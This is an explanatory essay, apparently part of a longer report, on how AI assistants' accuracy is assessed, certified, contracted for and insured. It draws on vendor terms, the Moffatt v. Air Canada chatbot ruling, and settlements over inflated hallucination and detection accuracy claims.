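An assessor with full access and no conflicts of interest may still measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American plans, describes assessment as an open technical problem. Researchers find it hard to agree on which risks matter most, to foresee how people will use a system, and to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

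The plans differ widely. Some would have auditors examine particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Others would license private organisations to certify models against specific claims, create a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. A plan that works for a refund assistant, where clerks can agree on the right answer, might not work for a general-purpose model.

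A badly designed requirement can also create work for auditors without protecting anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that a poor assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public, since a company can point to a favourable report when something goes wrong.

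The airline could have the same problem. If an auditor tests only whether the assistant quotes the published refund page accurately, the airline can truthfully advertise an independent audit. But that audit would not help passengers who receive the wrong clause quoted word for word.

In 2021, Britain's CDEI hoped for a flourishing assurance industry by the end of 2026. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that organisations were already carrying out AI assurance, but that the field remained fragmented and the efforts largely ad hoc. BSI's accreditation six months later brought order to one part of the field, the auditing of management systems, but did not create an agreed way to test a product's responses to customers.

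### The case for process certificates

A management-system certificate can still be useful to a buyer because it covers the vendor's procedures, which a product test does not. Those procedures determine what happens after the rules or the software change and a measured failure rate stops being valid.

An auditor who examines how vendors handle changes can find differences that their test reports don't show. Suppose two vendors offer assistants with the same measured failure rate, and the airline then extends its full-refund period from 24 hours to 48. The first vendor requires a named employee to replace the refund page, rerun the 3,000 test conversations, and switch the assistant off if it fails. The second has no such procedure, so its assistant keeps quoting 24 hours until passengers complain.

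The certificate also gives buyers some protection against a vendor that merely describes good procedures in its sales material, because an outsider has looked at the records and will return each year. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing risk, privacy and security while legislation lagged behind the technology. Voica is hardly neutral, since Synthesia benefits commercially from being trusted, but a common structure spares each customer from writing its own questionnaire.

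Certification costs money, and small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, particularly if they need both the international certificate and the European standard. A buyer who accepts only certified vendors would reject an uncertified five-person company that tests its assistant every day, without checking how often the assistant is wrong. The same buyer could accept a much larger company whose certified procedures allow a high failure rate.

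## What do vendors promise customers, and what happens when a claim is false?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise correct answers in their standard terms, so an airline that can't get a certificate for them won't get a guarantee there either. Both vendors leave customers to check what the model writes, and both limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. Passengers are not parties to those contracts, so the airline is responsible when its assistant misinforms one of them.

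### Who answers for the output

As early as GPT-3, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required a human to take "ultimate responsibility" for anything users published with the model's help. OpenAI also supplied a sentence that authors could use to declare that they had reviewed and edited the text.

OpenAI gave developers limited help with reviewing outputs. In Law Insider's *OpenAI's Terms of Service*, the lawyer Justin MacFayden describes generating about 50 pieces of text with GPT-3. OpenAI's content filter flagged almost every one as toxic, but he thought perhaps two deserved it. He also doubted that OpenAI could enforce some of its rules. For example, developers could demonstrate an unapproved application live to fewer than 25 people if they told the audience it was unapproved, but OpenAI had no obvious way to find out whether they had.

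By March 2023, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) warned customers that "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" might lead to incorrect output, and told them to evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate. OpenAI supplied the service "as is" and did not warrant that it would be accurate or free of errors. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. They left nearly all the risk with customers, who also had to defend OpenAI against claims arising from any product they built.

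Other vendors wrote similar terms. That October, Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability or accuracy and supplied their services "as is", which means the buyer accepts any faults, including hidden ones.

OpenAI later gave companies better terms than it had given the public. In its *Business Terms*, it warranted that the service would match its documentation and agreed to defend customers against claims that the service infringed a copyright or patent. It still disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

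### The contracts line by line

The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas's archived copy still includes the limit on liability and the customer's right to leave after a harmful update.

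| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | No promise; the customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy | No promise; the customer must evaluate outputs and tell its users to check facts independently |
| The service | Will match OpenAI's documentation "in all material respects" | Supplied "as is" and "as available" |
| Copyright and similar claims by third parties | OpenAI defends the customer and pays, with exceptions but no cap | Anthropic defends the customer and pays, with exceptions but no cap |
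| Most that the vendor will pay for other failures | The previous 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The previous 12 months' fees |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Generally excluded | Excluded |
| Updates | An email if an update "materially reduces" functionality, and a right to leave | No clause on model updates in the main terms, but the customer may leave at any time |

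Of these promises, OpenAI's promise that its service will match its documentation comes closest to a promise about quality. Its value depends on what the documentation covers. If the documentation only describes how to send a prompt and get text back, an assistant that gives the wrong refund deadline still meets the warranty.

Vendors of online services often promise a level of uptime, the share of time that the service is available. Anthropic makes no such promise in these terms and expressly declines to warrant uninterrupted use, though a large customer might negotiate an uptime promise. A promise of 99.9 per cent uptime, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month but does not limit how many answers can be wrong.

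An OpenAI customer may ask once a year for the latest reports by independent auditors on the company's security policies and controls. The Services Agreement does not provide for similar reports on accuracy, so the airline's refund clerks would not receive one.

The clause on updates is weaker than it looks. If OpenAI tells the airline that an update has materially reduced functionality, the airline has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. But an update could make the model faster and better at programming while raising the assistant's failure rate on refunds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. OpenAI would be unlikely to know about the refund failures, and might not regard them as reduced functionality if it did. The clause wouldn't require OpenAI to email the airline, which would have to discover the change by rerunning its own tests. The clause also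 doesn't cover features that OpenAI offers in beta.

### What a wrong answer would cost the vendor

The limit on liability can be very low, because access to a model is cheap. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 10,000 refund conversations a month and the airline pays the vendor one cent for each, or $1,200 a year. If the assistant's wrong answers cost two bereaved passengers a $600 discount each, their losses equal the most that the vendor would pay under either contract. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the assistant would give about 120 wrong answers a year.

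The airline would probably not recover even the $1,200, because it would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and neither vendor promised a correct answer.

OpenAI's customers must cover its liabilities and legal costs if a third party brings a claim related to their application, and the 12-month limit does not apply to that duty. If a passenger sued OpenAI over the refund assistant, the airline could therefore face an unlimited bill. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must defend it against claims about the data they supply or their violations of its usage rules, but have no general duty to cover claims about their own products.

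The vendors promise more about copyright, but again with exceptions. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI agrees to cover claims that a customer's use of the output infringes somebody's intellectual property. The promise excludes output that the customer has modified or used "in combination with" products from elsewhere. Anthropic has a similar exception. The airline's assistant would combine the model's text with the airline's own website and booking system, so the airline's lawyers would want to know whether the exception applies before they relied on the promise.

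A vendor has a reasonable argument for treating copyright and accuracy differently. It chooses the training data and can build filters against copying, but a guarantee of accuracy for every customer would cover products it had never seen. The vendor could still promise a failure rate on a defined task for one fixed version of a model.

OpenAI has also kept customers responsible as its products have begun to act for them. The same service terms make people who use its agents, called dots, responsible for what the agents do, including any purchases.

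### Jake Moffatt's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the discount.

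British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words", and it said it had offered a $200 coupon. But it argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

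Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but did not supply the relevant part. That defence failed for lack of evidence, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline.

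Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a person who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because Rivers made two $10 errors in Air Canada's favour when he added up the fares.

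The legal standard was reasonable care, not perfection, so evidence of testing could matter in a similar case. An airline could show, for example, that its clerks had checked 3,000 conversations. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and the ruling contains no test of its accuracy. It isn't clear that the chatbot used a language model. Testing might not be enough, though. If a chatbot gave one wrong answer in 1,000, the passenger who received it would still lose the discount, and a court would have to decide whether the airline should have done more.

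Rivers thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, but Anthropic's contract requires an airline that builds on its models to tell passengers not to rely on factual statements without checking them. No such warning featured in Moffatt's case, and a clear one might make a passenger's reliance less reasonable. It would also make the product less useful, since few passengers want to ask an assistant about refunds and then look up the answer themselves. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, so an airline cannot be sure the warning would protect it.

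### An error rate below one in 100,000

Moffatt's case concerned one wrong answer, but Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, got into trouble over a published failure rate. Its software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. These two figures are the same, so a hospital would need to know the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to learn anything from the second.

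Pieces based these rates on metrics it had developed itself. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General concluded in September 2024 that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

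The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the rate was accurate. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise about its future conduct. It lasts five years unless the state agrees to end it sooner. The company said the settlement was not financial, Healthcare Dive reported.

To address the gaps in the original claim, the undertaking requires Pieces to clearly disclose how it defines the metrics in its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the alternative of having an outside auditor substantiate the figures. A definition would let a hospital see, for instance, whether an omitted allergy counts as a severe hallucination or isn't counted as a hallucination at all. But it would not show that the rate was true. That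 would require someone to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error.

Pieces had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Even at the advertised rate, up to 54 of them could have contained a severe hallucination.

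### "98 percent" accurate

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up a similar claim in 2025. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed more than 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its complaint, the FTC cited independent testing that found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text, where random guessing would score about 50 per cent if people had written half of the test texts.

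The FTC alleged that Workado told customers it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when it had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. A detector that does well on academic papers could still be nearly useless for checking blog posts.

The complaint alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. On the second ground, a vendor can be at fault for publishing a figure it has not properly tested, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

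Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order after a public comment period. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, according to the FTC. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could lawfully sell a detector that is right 53 per cent of the time if it advertised that figure honestly.

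Both companies attracted regulators' attention because they had published numbers. A vendor that disclaims accuracy and publishes nothing runs less of this risk, which could discourage vendors from publishing the figures buyers need. But neither settlement stops a company from publishing a failure rate. A vendor that has defined its terms and kept its test results can publish one at much less risk, and its customers can check it.

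### Insurance in place of proof

Insurance could cover some of the losses that the contracts leave with the airline. An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses and charges a premium based on the amount it expects to pay. The copyright promises work in much the same way, in that OpenAI and Anthropic agree to pay if a customer faces a covered claim, but they do not state how often their models copy protected text.

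Suppose the airline buys a policy that repays every passenger its assistant misinforms. With 120,000 refund conversations a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and an average loss of $600, the insurer would expect to pay $72,000 a year and might charge $100,000. If the failure rate were 1 in 100, it would expect to pay $720,000 and might charge $1 million. In both cases the airline could truthfully advertise that it was insured against its assistant's mistakes. Passengers would know they could be repaid, but they couldn't tell from the advertisement whether the assistant failed in 1 of every 100 conversations or 1 of every 1,000.

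A low premium is some evidence that a product is reliable, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, and so has a reason to test the product before setting a price. But the insurer pays only for claims, and many wrong answers never lead to one. If an assistant handles 120,000 conversations a year and misinforms a passenger in one of every 100, but only one in 20 of those passengers notices and complains, it produces 60 claims. An assistant that handles as many conversations and fails once in 1,000 produces 120 claims if every misinformed passenger complains. The first assistant could therefore have the cheaper policy even though it fails ten times as often.

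If the insurance policy had a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the policyholder would bear the first $1,000 of each loss, so the insurer would pay nothing towards a lost $600 discount. The airline would also need to know whether the policy covers losses from quoting an accurate clause to the wrong passenger, and whether cover continues after the vendor changes the model.

When a wrong answer concerns a refund, compensation can be nearly as good as a correct answer, since a passenger who gets $600 back has lost only time. A hospital that relies on summaries of patients' allergies has more reason to ask how often they will be false.
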